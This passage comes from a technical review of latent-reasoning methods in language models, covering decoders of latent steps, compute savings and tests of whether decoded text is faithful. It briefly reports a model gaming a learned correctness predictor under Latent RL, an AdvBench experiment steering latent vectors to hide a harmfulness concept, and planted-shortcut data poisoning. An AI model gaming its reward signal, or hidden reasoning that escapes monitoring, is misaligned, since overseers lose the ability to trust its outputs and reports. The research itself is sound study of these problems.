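SIM-CoT's clearest benefit is stability. Coconut became unreliable as latent steps increased to eight, while SIM-CoT, with its decoder loss, kept improving. With five latent steps, SIM-CoT's vectors were 32.8 apart on average, farther than in a successful Coconut run.

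Wei and colleagues also tried mixing a soft token into each latent vector, as Latent Thoughts Tuning does. On GPT-2 this raised SIM-CoT's accuracy from 44.8% to 45.0%, or about three more problems solved out of 1,319, and the gains on the other three sets were 0.1 to 0.7 points. The decoder loss may already provide whatever benefit the soft token could give these models.

Decoders larger than the reasoner made the results worse. With the 1-billion-parameter model as reasoner, CODI scored 52.7% without a decoder, 56.1% with a decoder of the same size, 50.4% with one of 3 billion parameters and 50.0% with one of 8 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that a decoder copied from the reasoner works with the same kind of vectors, while a larger model has to adapt to unfamiliar ones. A stronger decoder may also guess more of each step, so that training does less to make the latent vector encode it.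 That could explain a smaller gain but not a drop below the model without a decoder, so mismatched vectors are probably at least part of the cause.

### Three other designs

Later designs change what the decoder rebuilds and how far it can influence the reasoning model. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents self-explainable latent reasoning (SELR), in which the reasoning model decodes its own latent steps, including for questions about images. *LatentRAG* (Zheng and Worring, 2026) rebuilds the thoughts and search queries of a model that searches for documents. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents discrete latent reasoning (DLR), which turns written solutions into pictures and compresses the pictures into codes.

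| Method | What the decoder rebuilds | Which network decodes | Do its errors reach the reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-CoT | One equation per latent step | A second network of the same architecture | Yes |
| SELR | One step, or the whole solution | The reasoning model | Yes |
| LatentRAG | Each thought and each search query | The reasoning model, with a small network in front | Yes |
| DLR | The whole solution | The decoder of a text-recognition model | Not during fine-tuning, but indirectly before and after it |

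None of these decoders receives the question.

### SELR: a model that decodes its own latent steps

SELR uses the same model to reason and to decode, so it needs no second network. The model first reasons in latent steps and answers. In a separate pass, it receives the latent vectors and an instruction to write out the reasoning they encode, but not the question or the image. Training adds the loss on this text to the loss on the answer. The text is either the whole solution, rebuilt from all the vectors, or one randomly chosen step, rebuilt from its own vector.

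For images, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads pictures and text, on 100,000 questions. Each came with a summary of the question, a caption of the picture and a passage of reasoning, so the model takes three latent steps. The table gives averages over six sets of image questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.9% | 49.9 |
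| Written reasoning | 61.3% | 218.8 |
| Latent steps, loss on the answer only | 61.5% | 15.6 |
| SELR, rebuilding the whole solution | 63.7% | 15.7 |
| SELR, rebuilding single steps | 63.3% to 63.5% | 13.3 to 13.5 |

The decoding loss adds about two points over the same latent steps without it. SELR scores less than one point above the original model, and its responses are shorter mostly on the three sets where the original model writes at length. On AI2D, a set of diagram questions, the original model uses five tokens and SELR uses eight. On MathVista, which tests mathematics in pictures, SELR took 0.81 seconds per question, compared with 1.64 for the original model and 7.05 for the model with written reasoning. On MM-Vet, which includes free-form writing, accuracy fell from 44.4% to between 36.1% and 41.9%.

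Text-only mathematics is harder for SELR. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model with six latent steps scored 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 64.1% for written reasoning. Without the single-step loss in the first stage of training, SELR scored 38.0%. Zhao and colleagues argue that the remaining gap is due to SELR's small budget, because the written model falls to 10.3% when they cut it off after six tokens. But that model was trained to write complete solutions, not to work in six tokens, so its cut-off score is weak evidence of what six tokens could hold.

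Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate how similar the decoded text was to the reference solutions. SELR scored higher than Heima, an earlier method with a separate 8-billion-parameter decoder for each of the three latent steps. This shows that the vectors and the decoder together can reproduce a standard solution, but not that the model followed that solution.

### LatentRAG: rebuilding search queries

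A search agent is a language model that answers a question over several rounds. In each round it writes a thought and a search query, then reads the documents that come back. LatentRAG replaces the thought with 4 placeholder tokens and the query with 16, and uses the model's hidden states at those positions instead of text. The model computes each group in one forward pass, without feeding one vector back to produce the next, so these aren't latent steps in the strict sense. A small network passes the query's hidden states directly to the search model, so the search doesn't require text.

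Zheng and Worring trained LatentRAG to imitate existing agents that write everything out, such as Search-R1. The decoding loss makes the model rebuild the original thought and query from the hidden states alone. Without this loss, the average share of exactly correct answers across seven question sets fell from 43.5% to 40.6%. Search-R1 scored 42.5%.

| Method, 7-billion-parameter model | Time per question | Output tokens | Successive forward passes |
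|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 5,372 ms | 169 | 169 |
| LatentRAG, no text | 593 ms | 6 | 12 |
| LatentRAG, with decoded text | 1,970 ms | 153 | 53 |

Decoding brings the number of output tokens almost back to Search-R1's. LatentRAG with decoding is still faster than Search-R1 because the text of each round doesn't depend on the text of the others, so the model can write all the thoughts and queries in parallel. But when Search-R1 ran on vLLM, a program that speeds up text generation, it took 1,506 milliseconds, less than LatentRAG with decoding. Zheng and Worring ran LatentRAG without such optimisation, so a fair comparison could favour either. The hidden states can be stored and decoded later, so decoding makes most sense for someone who needs the text for only a few questions.

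LatentRAG offers an unusual chance to compare the decoded text with what the model did, because the search system uses the hidden states directly. In one printed example, the question is which of two films came out first. Search-R1 searched for "The Beginning or The End" and got a document about a 1971 book with a similar title. LatentRAG's decoded query is the same except for one capital letter, but its search found the right film. The hidden states may have carried the fact that a film was wanted, which the decoded query leaves out. Zheng and Worring's fine-tuning of LatentRAG's search model could also explain the difference. Running the decoded queries through that search model and comparing the documents with those found from the hidden states would show which explanation is right. Zheng and Worring report that LatentRAG finds 59% of Search-R1's documents, but this doesn't measure how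 well the decoded queries match the hidden states.

In two other examples, a name in the decoded text doesn't match the answer. Asked who led the inquiry into the Iraq war, LatentRAG answered "Sir John Chilcott", while the decoded thought has "Sir John Chilworth". The correct name is Chilcot, and it was in the document the model had just retrieved. For Montmorency, the dog in *Three Men in a Boat*, the decoded thought has "Montmorencie" and the answer has "Montmoreiras". Zheng and Worring suggest that latent representations suit abstract concepts better than exact wording. If so, the decoder and the model fill in the spelling separately, and the decoded name isn't the one the model used.

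### Rendered compression: a partly blocked decoder

DLR doesn't feed back continuous vectors at all. Like Token Assorted, it gives the model extra vocabulary entries that stand for compressed text:

1. A program renders a written solution as an image. The encoder of DeepSeek-OCR2, a model for reading text in images, turns the image into a short sequence of vectors, and the nearest of 10,000 codebook vectors replaces each one. A decoder learns to rebuild the written solution from these codes.
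2. The language model learns to write the codes for a question, followed by the answer. The decoder continues to train on the same codes, but a stop-gradient operation keeps its errors from changing the language model.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the language model for correct answers, a correct format and useful decoded text. To judge the text, a frozen language model reads the question and the decoded solution and gives its own answer, which earns a reward if it is right.

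Chang and colleagues block the decoder in the second stage so that it can translate the codes without interfering with how the model learns to use them. The decoder still has some influence, since it helps to form the codebook in the first stage and its text affects the reward in the third. Removing the reward for useful text lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.3% to 59.6% on GSM8K-Aug and from 18.3% to 16.2% on GSM-Hard, a version with larger numbers. Removing it made little or no difference on two easier sets.

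The reward resembles the test for a sufficient readout, but the frozen model also receives the question and may be able to solve many school problems without the decoded text. In those cases the reward gives no information about the text.

The complete method used 6.5 codes on GSM8K-Aug, where written reasoning used 127 tokens and scored 81.2%. The comparison with other latent methods isn't informative, because CODI (7.1%) and Coconut (16.1%) score below a model that answers directly (26.2%) in the same table.

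As with Token Assorted's codes, the decoder has to supply most of the wording. The 6.5 codes carry at most about 86 bits, less than one bit for each token of the written solution. In one printed example, James runs sprints of 60 metres, but the decoded text says that he runs "180 miles in a sprint". In another, Eliza earns overtime pay, but the decoded text is about someone called Ethan and "extra comic pays". The numbers are right in both, as are the answers, 540 and 460. Chang and colleagues call these errors inconsequential. They are for an arithmetic problem, but in a medical or legal question a reader could want to check the person and the unit.

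### Text that owes little to the latent step

Training rewards a decoder for producing probable text, whatever information makes that text probable. The decoder can draw on the latent vector, the tokens it has already written, and patterns common in such solutions. The name Ethan and the unit miles must have come from those patterns. A fluent step therefore isn't evidence that the vector contained all of the step's content.

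Keeping the question away from the decoder removes the most obvious shortcut, but the latent vectors can still carry the question's numbers because they come from a model that has just read it. In Coconut and SIM-CoT, the first latent vector is the hidden state at the end of the question, before any latent vector has been fed back into the model. A decoder could therefore solve the problem itself from the latent vectors. Suppose a model encodes "3 books, 400 pages, 20 a day" in its latent steps and then guesses 80. The decoder could still write 3\*400=1200 and 1200/20=60, a correct calculation that the model never made.

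Zhao and colleagues present the following example as an unfaithful readout. A ship sails at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the question is how long the return takes. The decoded text is 4−1=3, 3\*10=30, 30/6=5, but the model answers 2. The decoder couldn't have guessed 4, 1, 10 and 6, so the latent steps did hold the problem's numbers. The model might have computed 5 and then failed to use it, or the decoder might have done the calculation itself.

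They also had GPT-4o rate from 0 to 1 how well the decoded text agrees with the model's answer. For their best variant, the average was 0.53 when the answer was correct and 0.24 when it was wrong. They take the difference as a sign that the text reflects genuine reasoning. But a decoder that always wrote the standard solution would also score higher on correct answers, because they agree with that solution and wrong answers don't. The low score on wrong answers matters more, because readers mostly need the text to find out what went wrong.

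The training data make this problem worse. The decoders learn to write reference solutions or, in LatentRAG, the steps of agents that reached the correct answer, so their training includes almost no vectors from mistaken calculations paired with descriptions of the mistakes. SIM-CoT's decoder would probably complete 3\*400= with 1200 even if the model had carried 1400 forward.

### Controls that could tell the difference

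The simplest control is to shuffle the latent steps. The decoder receives the vectors from one problem, and the test measures how likely it is to write the solution to another. The information that the vector supplies about a written step is roughly

gain = log₂ p(step | its own latent vector) − log₂ p(step | a vector from another problem)

If the decoder gives 3\*400=1200 a probability of 0.5 from the right vector and 0.001 from a wrong one, the gain is about 9 bits. A gain near zero means that the text comes from patterns the decoder has learned rather than from the vector. Computing the gain separately for each token works best. The 3 and the 400 should have a large gain, but the 1200 will have almost none if the decoder can calculate it from the tokens before it. Invented names and units should also have none.

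Swapping vectors within a problem tests whether each latent step holds its own content. Swapping z₁ and z₂ in John's problem should make SIM-CoT's decoder write the two equations in the opposite order. If the decoder wrote the same equation from both vectors, the steps would have merged, as in the collapsed Coconut models.

A decoder might read a problem's numbers from the latent vectors and solve the problem itself. Shuffling the vectors between problems can't rule this out, because vectors from another problem contain different numbers. Ruling it out requires a second control, a decoder of the same size trained on the question alone. If this decoder writes the steps as accurately as the real one, the decoded text is no evidence of reasoning in the latent steps. The text might still be faithful, since the model and the question-only decoder could both have followed the standard solution.

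Problems that the model gets wrong can show whether a decoder is reading the latent steps or solving the problem itself. A question-only decoder has no information about which mistake the model made. Researchers could therefore collect the model's wrong answers and count how often each decoder's text leads to the same wrong answer. For Tom's ship, a faithful readout would have to reach the model's answer of 2. If the decoder that sees the latent steps does no better than the question-only one on such problems, it is writing its own solution.

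Wei and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Zheng and Worring report neither a shuffled-latent control nor a question-only decoder, and Chang and colleagues include neither in their main experiments. The ablations in these papers remove the decoder's loss or reward from training and measure the change in accuracy, which shows whether the decoder helps the model learn. SELR's agreement score on wrong answers comes closest to the last of these tests, but without a question-only decoder for comparison, we can't tell whether 0.24 is better than chance.

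## Measuring how much computation is saved

Papers on latent reasoning often report their savings as a ratio of token counts. That ratio can leave out work that produces no visible token, and it doesn't show whether the latent steps or the training produced the accuracy. Anyone comparing designs needs four measurements:

1. Count the forward passes, including latent steps, markers, repeated revisions and any decoder that a reader will need.
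2. Time the model on the hardware and software that will run it.
3. Compare its accuracy with that of a model that had the same training but writes out its reasoning.
4. Remove the latent steps and measure accuracy again. If it stays the same, a model that answers directly would be cheaper still.

### Why one latent step per token saves little

Token counts are a good measure of computation for ordinary text models. Each generated token corresponds to exactly one forward pass and one billing unit (*LiveK12Bench*, 2026). In latent reasoning, however, many passes produce no token.

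A latent step skips only the multiplication by W and the choice of a token. In GPT-2 small, W holds about 39 million of the model's 124 million parameters, so skipping it removes nearly a third of the multiplications. The share is smaller in larger models, about 7% in Llama 3.1 8B, because the layers grow faster than W does. Soft Thinking and Latent-SFT still do this multiplication because they need the probabilities to weight their mixtures, and reading a latent step with the logit lens also requires it.

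Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, timed three ways of reasoning about programming problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. One model wrote its reasoning as text. NF-CoT, an earlier method, produced 64 latent vectors one after another. Their method, LLoCoT, started from 64 learned vectors and revised all of them together, twice. The table gives averages per problem, and the time per pass is calculated from the two rows above it.

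| | Written reasoning | NF-CoT | LLoCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning passes | 81.5 | 64 | 2 |
| Time spent on them | 2.47 s | 1.98 s | 0.06 s |
| Time per pass | 30 ms | 31 ms | 30 ms |
| All passes, including the answer | 514.4 | 457.1 | 403.1 |
| Total time | 15.16 s | 13.73 s | 11.47 s |
| Arithmetic operations | 1.7 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Peak memory | 3.3 GiB | 6.3 GiB | 6.3 GiB |

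A latent step in NF-CoT took as long as a written token. NF-CoT replaced 81.5 tokens with 64 steps, so its reasoning was only 20% faster. To save much time, a method has to make each latent step stand for several tokens or process many positions in one pass.

The answer limits the saving too. With r reasoning tokens, k latent steps and a answer tokens, the speedup is roughly

speedup = (r + a) / (k + a)

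In these tests the answers were programs of about 430 tokens, so removing the reasoning altogether would have saved only 16% of the passes. LLoCoT's reasoning phase was about 42 times shorter than the written reasoning phase, but its total time was only 24% shorter, and part of that came from shorter answers. The original model, with no fine-tuning and no reasoning, was the slowest at 22.59 seconds because it wrote the longest answers.

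### Timing the model

The number of successive passes predicts waiting time well when the hardware has spare capacity. Zheng and Worring state the same condition for their pass counts for LatentRAG. LLoCoT needs very few successive passes, but it performs 1.6 times as many arithmetic operations as written reasoning and uses almost twice the memory.

Grau García and colleagues ran one request at a time on a single GPU, with ten warm-up runs and three measurements for each of 128 prompts. This carefully measures how long one user waits, but a busy server handles many requests together and has less idle capacity for LLoCoT's extra arithmetic. Operators of such servers should measure answers per second at their usual load, and run the written baseline with equally well-optimised software.

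What counts as a step also differs between methods. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) start from random noise and refine eight vectors together over 20 steps. Each step combines predictions made with and without the question, so it takes two runs of the model, which a GPU can do in parallel. They report 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning at a quarter of its latency.

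Ouali and colleagues also report two accuracies for the same latent vectors. In one configuration, the model itself answered 50.7% of school mathematics problems correctly, while a decoder that wrote the vectors out as text answered 61.3% correctly. The decoder generates a chain of thought token by token, so the computation needed for the higher score includes the decoder's passes.

### Accuracy on school arithmetic

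On GSM8K-Aug, Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared Coconut and CODI with written reasoning and with models that answer immediately. They trained every model except the GPT-2 version of CODI, which Shen and colleagues had released. They included the answer in the token counts and counted each latent step as one token.

| Method | GPT-2 small: accuracy | Tokens | Llama-3.2-1B: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
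| No reasoning | 16.8% | 3.2 | 30.1% | 4.2 |
| Written reasoning | 41.6% | 31.0 | 59.4% | 29.7 |
| Coconut | 33.1% | 9.2 | 35.7% | 10.2 |
| CODI | 42.2% | 12.3 | 56.0% | 13.2 |

CODI matches the accuracy of written reasoning on GPT-2 and scores 3.4 points lower on Llama, while using about 2.3 to 2.5 times fewer tokens. Coconut uses even fewer tokens but is far less accurate on Llama. Both methods take six latent steps, and CODI's token count is probably higher because it writes "The answer is:" before the number. Coconut's count is exactly six higher than that of the model with no reasoning, so it apparently leaves out the markers that start and end latent reasoning.

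It is tempting to combine accuracy and length into one score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) defines efficiency as the number of correct answers per thousand output tokens:

efficiency = 1000 · (share correct) / (average tokens)

On Llama this gives 20 for written reasoning, 35 for Coconut, 42 for CODI and 72 for no reasoning at all. The model with no reasoning comes out best because it uses so few tokens, although it gets 70% of the problems wrong. A more useful comparison divides the accuracy gained over answering directly by the extra tokens spent:

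gain per token = (accuracy − accuracy with no reasoning) / (tokens − tokens with no reasoning)

On Llama, written reasoning gains 1.1 points per token, CODI gains 2.9 and Coconut gains 0.9. Coconut's latent steps therefore gain slightly less than written tokens on this model, though they gain 2.7 points each on GPT-2.

The Coconut figure for Llama is uncertain. Shen and colleagues published 45.3% for the same combination, 9.6 points higher than Dilgren and Wiegreffe's figure. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspect that different training settings explain the gap, and they trust their lower figure partly because Hao and colleagues reported 31.7% for Coconut on the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

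Differences in training time can also bias a comparison. On GPT-2, Coconut made 50 passes over the arithmetic training data, CODI made 40, and the written-reasoning model made 25. The Llama models all made ten passes, so the Llama columns give a fairer comparison.

### Stopping the reasoning early

To find out how many latent steps a model needs, Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped latent reasoning after zero to five steps by inserting the marker that ends it, and compared each answer with the answer after all six. For written reasoning, they removed whole steps instead. The table shows how much of its reasoning a model needed, on average, before its answer stopped changing. PrOntoQA, like ProsQA, is a set of logic puzzles.

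| Task and model | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, GPT-2 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| ProsQA, GPT-2 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| ProsQA, Llama | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| PrOntoQA, GPT-2 | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| PrOntoQA, Llama | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the latent steps almost never changed the answer. On arithmetic, the answer from the Llama version of CODI settled after about 2.3 of its six steps. The model couldn't necessarily stop there, because nobody knows in advance which questions will settle early, and the settled answer may be wrong.

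In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues tested a Llama version of CODI only on problems that need three calculations. Accuracy rose notably at the fifth latent step and did not improve with the sixth. The average over GSM8K-Aug, which includes many easier problems, can therefore hide how many steps the harder ones need.

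Dilgren and Wiegreffe also replaced each latent vector with the average vector for its position, which removes whatever is specific to the question. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 points. On arithmetic it fell by 26.0 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI on GPT-2, and by 5.8 and 25.0 points respectively on Llama. The latent steps on arithmetic do contain useful information, but it is less useful than these drops suggest. Both GPT-2 models scored well below the GPT-2 model that never reasons, so the average vectors probably interfered with their answers.

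### One model with three ways of answering

Coconut and CODI see written solutions during training, so a separate model trained only on answers is an unfair baseline. Cywinski and colleagues therefore trained one model to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent steps, depending on markers in the prompt. All three modes share weights, so a difference in accuracy should come from the reasoning done at the time of answering.

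In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 36.7% on GSM8K when it answered directly, 41.6% with latent steps and 42.1% with written reasoning. Compared with answering directly, latent steps raised accuracy from 67.8% to 83.3% on MultiArith, a simpler set of arithmetic problems, and made no difference on CommonsenseQA.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe repeated the test for both latent methods and both base models. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K-Aug. The last column comes from their earlier experiment, in which they trained each latent model for that mode alone.

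| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Latent steps | Latent steps, trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 22.4% | 41.3% | 22.1% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 27.8% | 37.2% | 33.7% | 42.2% |
| Llama, Coconut | 29.2% | 59.4% | 30.1% | 35.7% |
| Llama, CODI | 36.1% | 53.6% | 33.7% | 56.0% |

Written reasoning scores 3.5 to 29.3 points higher than latent steps. Only the GPT-2 version of CODI clearly scores higher with its latent steps than when it answers directly.

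On the logic puzzles, every model's scores with latent steps and with direct answers were within 0.4 points of each other. With separate training, GPT-2 scored 76.0% on ProsQA without reasoning and 98.0% with Coconut, but in the shared model both modes scored 94.2%. Most of Coconut's apparent advantage therefore seems to come from its training rather than from the latent steps it takes when answering.

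The control is less decisive for arithmetic. Training for three modes at once lowered the accuracy of latent steps by 6 to 22 points compared with training for them alone, while written reasoning lost much less, so the control measures how little latent steps add in a model with a weak latent mode. The separately trained Llama version of CODI scored 56.0%, well above any of the direct answers, and lost 25 points when average vectors replaced its latent steps, so it probably does a large part of its arithmetic in those steps.

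Results outside these two methods are mixed. When Liu and colleagues removed the latent steps from Latent Thoughts Tuning at test time, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 9.1 points lower and the 8-billion one 6.5 points lower. These drops may be partly because the models never trained without those steps, so they also trained versions with filler tokens throughout. These versions scored 11.3 and 7.2 points lower than the full method, which confirms that the latent steps help.

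For images, *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) replaced the latent vectors of four models, including Monet, in several ways. In every model, at least one uninformative replacement left accuracy about the same, which is enough to show that the model didn't need its usual latent vectors to reach that score.

### Disturbing the steps and planting shortcuts

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues disturbed latent steps instead of removing them. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on PrOntoQA, with either written reasoning or five Coconut steps. They then trained simple classifiers to detect a concept, such as whether a request is harmful, in the models' internal vectors. Guided by the classifiers, they made the smallest change to a vector that would hide the concept, and GPT-4o judged whether the response changed as intended.

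| Model | Written reasoning disturbed | Latent steps disturbed | All tokens disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9% | 9.6% | 100% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 11.9% | 0% | 9.4% |

These are success rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. When the target was a personality trait, changes to the written reasoning succeeded 47% to 100% of the time, while changes to the latent steps succeeded at most 18% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the written reasoning because it normally has many more positions to change than the five latent steps.

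They also swapped the reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The Llama 3 model's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4% when it was given another question's written reasoning, but barely changed, from 60.9% to 61.0%, when it was given another question's latent steps. Across the four models, swapping latent steps changed 8% to 23% of answers, so the steps did influence the output, but accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points.

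Their view that latent vectors are only placeholders fits the logic-puzzle results. But the models learned to use latent steps on PrOntoQA, which doesn't require them, and were then tested on tasks that don't require a chain of exact intermediate results. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about CODI on arithmetic, where replacing the latent vectors seriously hurt performance.

Their other experiments concern shortcuts. They changed the MMLU training questions so that option C was correct about 75% of the time, then tested the Coconut model on questions with balanced options. About 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on the original questions. For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, they added passages related to the correct answer to the training examples. That model scored almost 100% when a test passage pointed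 to the right answer, 13% without such passages and close to zero when the passage pointed to a wrong one.

A latent model can look efficient because it has learned a shortcut, since exploiting a pattern in the data takes few steps. It's therefore worth measuring accuracy on a test set that lacks the training data's patterns before crediting the latent steps. It is less clear whether latent reasoning makes models more prone to shortcuts. On HotpotQA, errors caused by the planted passages jumped from 20% to nearly 100% after the first round of training, when latent steps first replaced text. But the experiment didn't include a model trained on the same biased data with written reasoning throughout, so longer training alone might explain the jump.

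### Reinforcement learning has not closed the gap

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved written reasoning, so it might improve latent steps too. Özeren and Assenmacher tested this on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025). The solutions they trained on contained full sentences as well as equations, so the written reasoning was several times longer than in GSM8K-Aug. The latent model took six Coconut steps. The table shows the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts and the average response length.

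| Training | GSM8K | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 76.0% | 105 | 32.0% | 290 |
| Written reasoning, then GRPO | 82.5% | 216 | 50.0% | 366 |
| Latent steps | 29.9% | 19 | 12.4% | 19 |
| Latent steps, then GRPO | 24.1% | 19 | 14.0% | 18 |
| Latent steps, then Latent RL | 30.1% | 19 | 13.2% | 19 |

The latent model writes no tokens between the question and the answer, so GRPO, which trains a model through the tokens it writes, can adjust its reasoning only indirectly. GRPO also usually makes written reasoning longer, and here it doubled the length on GSM8K, while the latent model always takes six steps. Models that reason in text therefore get part of their improvement from reinforcement learning by using more computation.

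Latent RL, their own method, is meant to train the steps directly. An added layer learns to predict from each latent vector whether the answer will be correct, and training then adjusts the model to raise those predictions. The training was unstable. When they froze the added layer, the training loss fell smoothly but accuracy didn't improve. They suggest that the frozen layer's predictions became outdated as the model changed, and that the model learned to get high predictions without reasoning better.

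More latent steps didn't help. In tests with 2, 4, 6, 16 and 64 steps, accuracy dropped sharply at 64. The model had trained with at most six, so this shows only that extra steps don't help a model that hasn't trained with them. What each latent step replaces also matters. On GSM8K, a model solved 17.9% of problems in a single attempt when its latent steps replaced whole written steps, but only 7.5% when each replaced a fixed 12 tokens, which can cut a written step in half.

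The latent models' responses are 5 to 15 times shorter than the written model's, but they score 46 points lower on GSM8K and 20 points lower on MATH500. Özeren and Assenmacher didn't train a model to answer directly, so it's unclear from the results whether the six steps helped at all.

### From 30 tokens to thousands

Much of this evidence comes from written solutions of about 25 tokens, while strong reasoning models often write thousands. Longer chains should favour latent reasoning in one respect, because the answer is a smaller share of the response. CODI replaces about four written tokens with each latent step, but its speedup is only about 2.3 because the answer takes up much of its short response. If the same ratio held for 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 200-token answer, the speedup would be about 3.5.

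Keeping that ratio would require around 720 latent steps, and these experiments don't show that Coconut or CODI can be trained with that many. Training is manageable with five or six steps. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained a Coconut model in about one hour on eight GPUs, compared with four hours for written reasoning. With 720 steps, however, Coconut would need 721 sequential passes for every training example, and the error signal would have to travel back through all of them. Methods that give each latent step its own target can avoid this problem, and one of them, Latent-SFT, already reasons for hundreds of steps.

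Keeping only six steps would instead require each vector to replace hundreds of tokens. Özeren and Assenmacher's results suggest that this fails on mathematics even at moderate lengths, since their latent model solved well under half as many MATH500 problems as the model that reasoned in text. Their model was small and was trained on school problems easier than those in MATH500, so a larger model with suitable training might do better.

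*RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that replaces about 2,840 tokens of reasoning with ten latent tokens, and its developers report comparable quality. On 1,000 samples, total time fell by 71.1%, a speedup of about 3.5 times, although reasoning tokens fell 284-fold. The remaining time includes processing the input and writing the rest of the output. The full output averages 122 tokens per sample, including the latent ones.

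The system makes recommendations, which may not depend on a long series of exact results. Mathematical proofs and large programs do, and an error in one hidden step can make everything after it wrong. For those tasks, the short-chain results support only the prediction that a latent model saves time if each step replaces several tokens. Its accuracy has to be measured again at the length where it will be used.

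## Testing whether the decoded text is what the model used

Latent steps can save computation even if no one can read them, but anyone who relies on the decoded text needs to know whether it describes the calculation that produced the answer. The text can be a fluent, correct solution without describing that calculation. The table lists three tests that help settle this, from least to most demanding.

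| Test | Procedure | Control | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Look for the problem's own solution in the readout | Solutions to other problems | Both turn up about equally often |
| Sufficiency | Turn the decoded text back into inputs and feed them in place of the latent steps | No latent steps, and text decoded from another problem | Accuracy is no higher than with the controls |
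| Causality | Change one decoded number inside the latent steps and work out in advance which answer should follow | A random edit of the same size, and an edit that keeps the number | The answer stays the same, or changes to something nobody predicted |

The tests are worth running only on tasks where removing the latent steps lowers accuracy. For Coconut and CODI, these have mostly been arithmetic tasks rather than logic puzzles.

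### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the specificity test on 1,194 arithmetic problems with four models, versions of Coconut and CODI built on both GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B. Their program takes the ten tokens the logit lens scores highest for each latent vector, then works backward from the answer.

For Carmen's puzzles, the last written step is 30 + 40, so the program looks for a 30 and a 40 and finds them in vectors 1 and 4. The operands of each product must come before it, and they do, in vectors 0 and 3, so the program counts the solution as found. It ignores plus and multiplication signs because the vectors rarely decode to them.

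A problem can have several valid solutions, so the program accepts any of up to ten. A lenient setting also allows operands to come from the question instead of the vectors. The table gives the share of correctly answered problems where the program found a valid solution.

| Where operands may come from | Coconut on GPT-2 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| The latent vectors only | 65% | 8% to 17% |
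| The latent vectors or the question | 93% | 65% to 71% |

The other three models mostly show intermediate results without their operands. For example, one question asks what Terry spends in 30 days on 2 yogurts a day at 4 for $5. The GPT-2 version of CODI shows 60, the number of yogurts, in the first vector and 15, the number of packs, in the third. A reader has to work out from the question how each number was calculated.

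As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe drew five solutions at random from other problems with the same number of steps. Even on the lenient setting, the program found at least one of the five only 2% to 8% of the time. So the lists are specific to the problem, and ten tokens per vector aren't enough to produce arbitrary solutions.

However, a solution from another problem is a fairly weak control because it mostly contains different numbers. A stronger control would be a wrong solution to the same problem, such as 10 × 8 = 80, 5 × 3 = 15 and 80 + 15 = 95 for the problem about Carmen. If the vectors contained many combinations of the numbers in the question, this wrong solution would appear too, and finding the right one would be weaker evidence of which calculation the model followed.

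The program found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong. In one of them, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The Coconut model's vectors contain 40 and 100, and the correct answer, 60, is further down the list at the position where the model answers. But the model answers 140, apparently because it added the allowance instead of subtracting it. A reader who searched only for the expected solution would find it and conclude that the model had reasoned correctly.

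The program also misses valid solutions. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The Coconut model's vectors show 36 and 46, then the total, 122. The search failed because the written solution includes an intermediate step, 36 + 40 = 76, that the model skipped. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on how much the vectors contain.

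Longer solutions are harder to find. On the lenient setting, the share found for Coconut on GPT-2 falls from 99% for two-step problems to 38% for five-step ones, and the share for CODI on GPT-2 falls from 85% to 20%. Both models always take six latent steps, so a longer solution has less room. The rapid decline between two and five steps is a reason for caution about reading hundreds of reasoning steps this way.

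### Recovering a solution without knowing it in advance

A user who already has the correct solution doesn't need a readout. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore designed a second method, forward chaining, which starts from the latent vectors alone:

1. For each vector, the program assumes that the top whole number in the list is the result of a step.
2. It lists the ways to get that number by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two or three operands. These may come from the question, from earlier results or from the list at an earlier vector.
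3. It tests each candidate by changing one number in the question and running the model again. The top number at that vector should change exactly as the candidate predicts. Each candidate gets three such tests.
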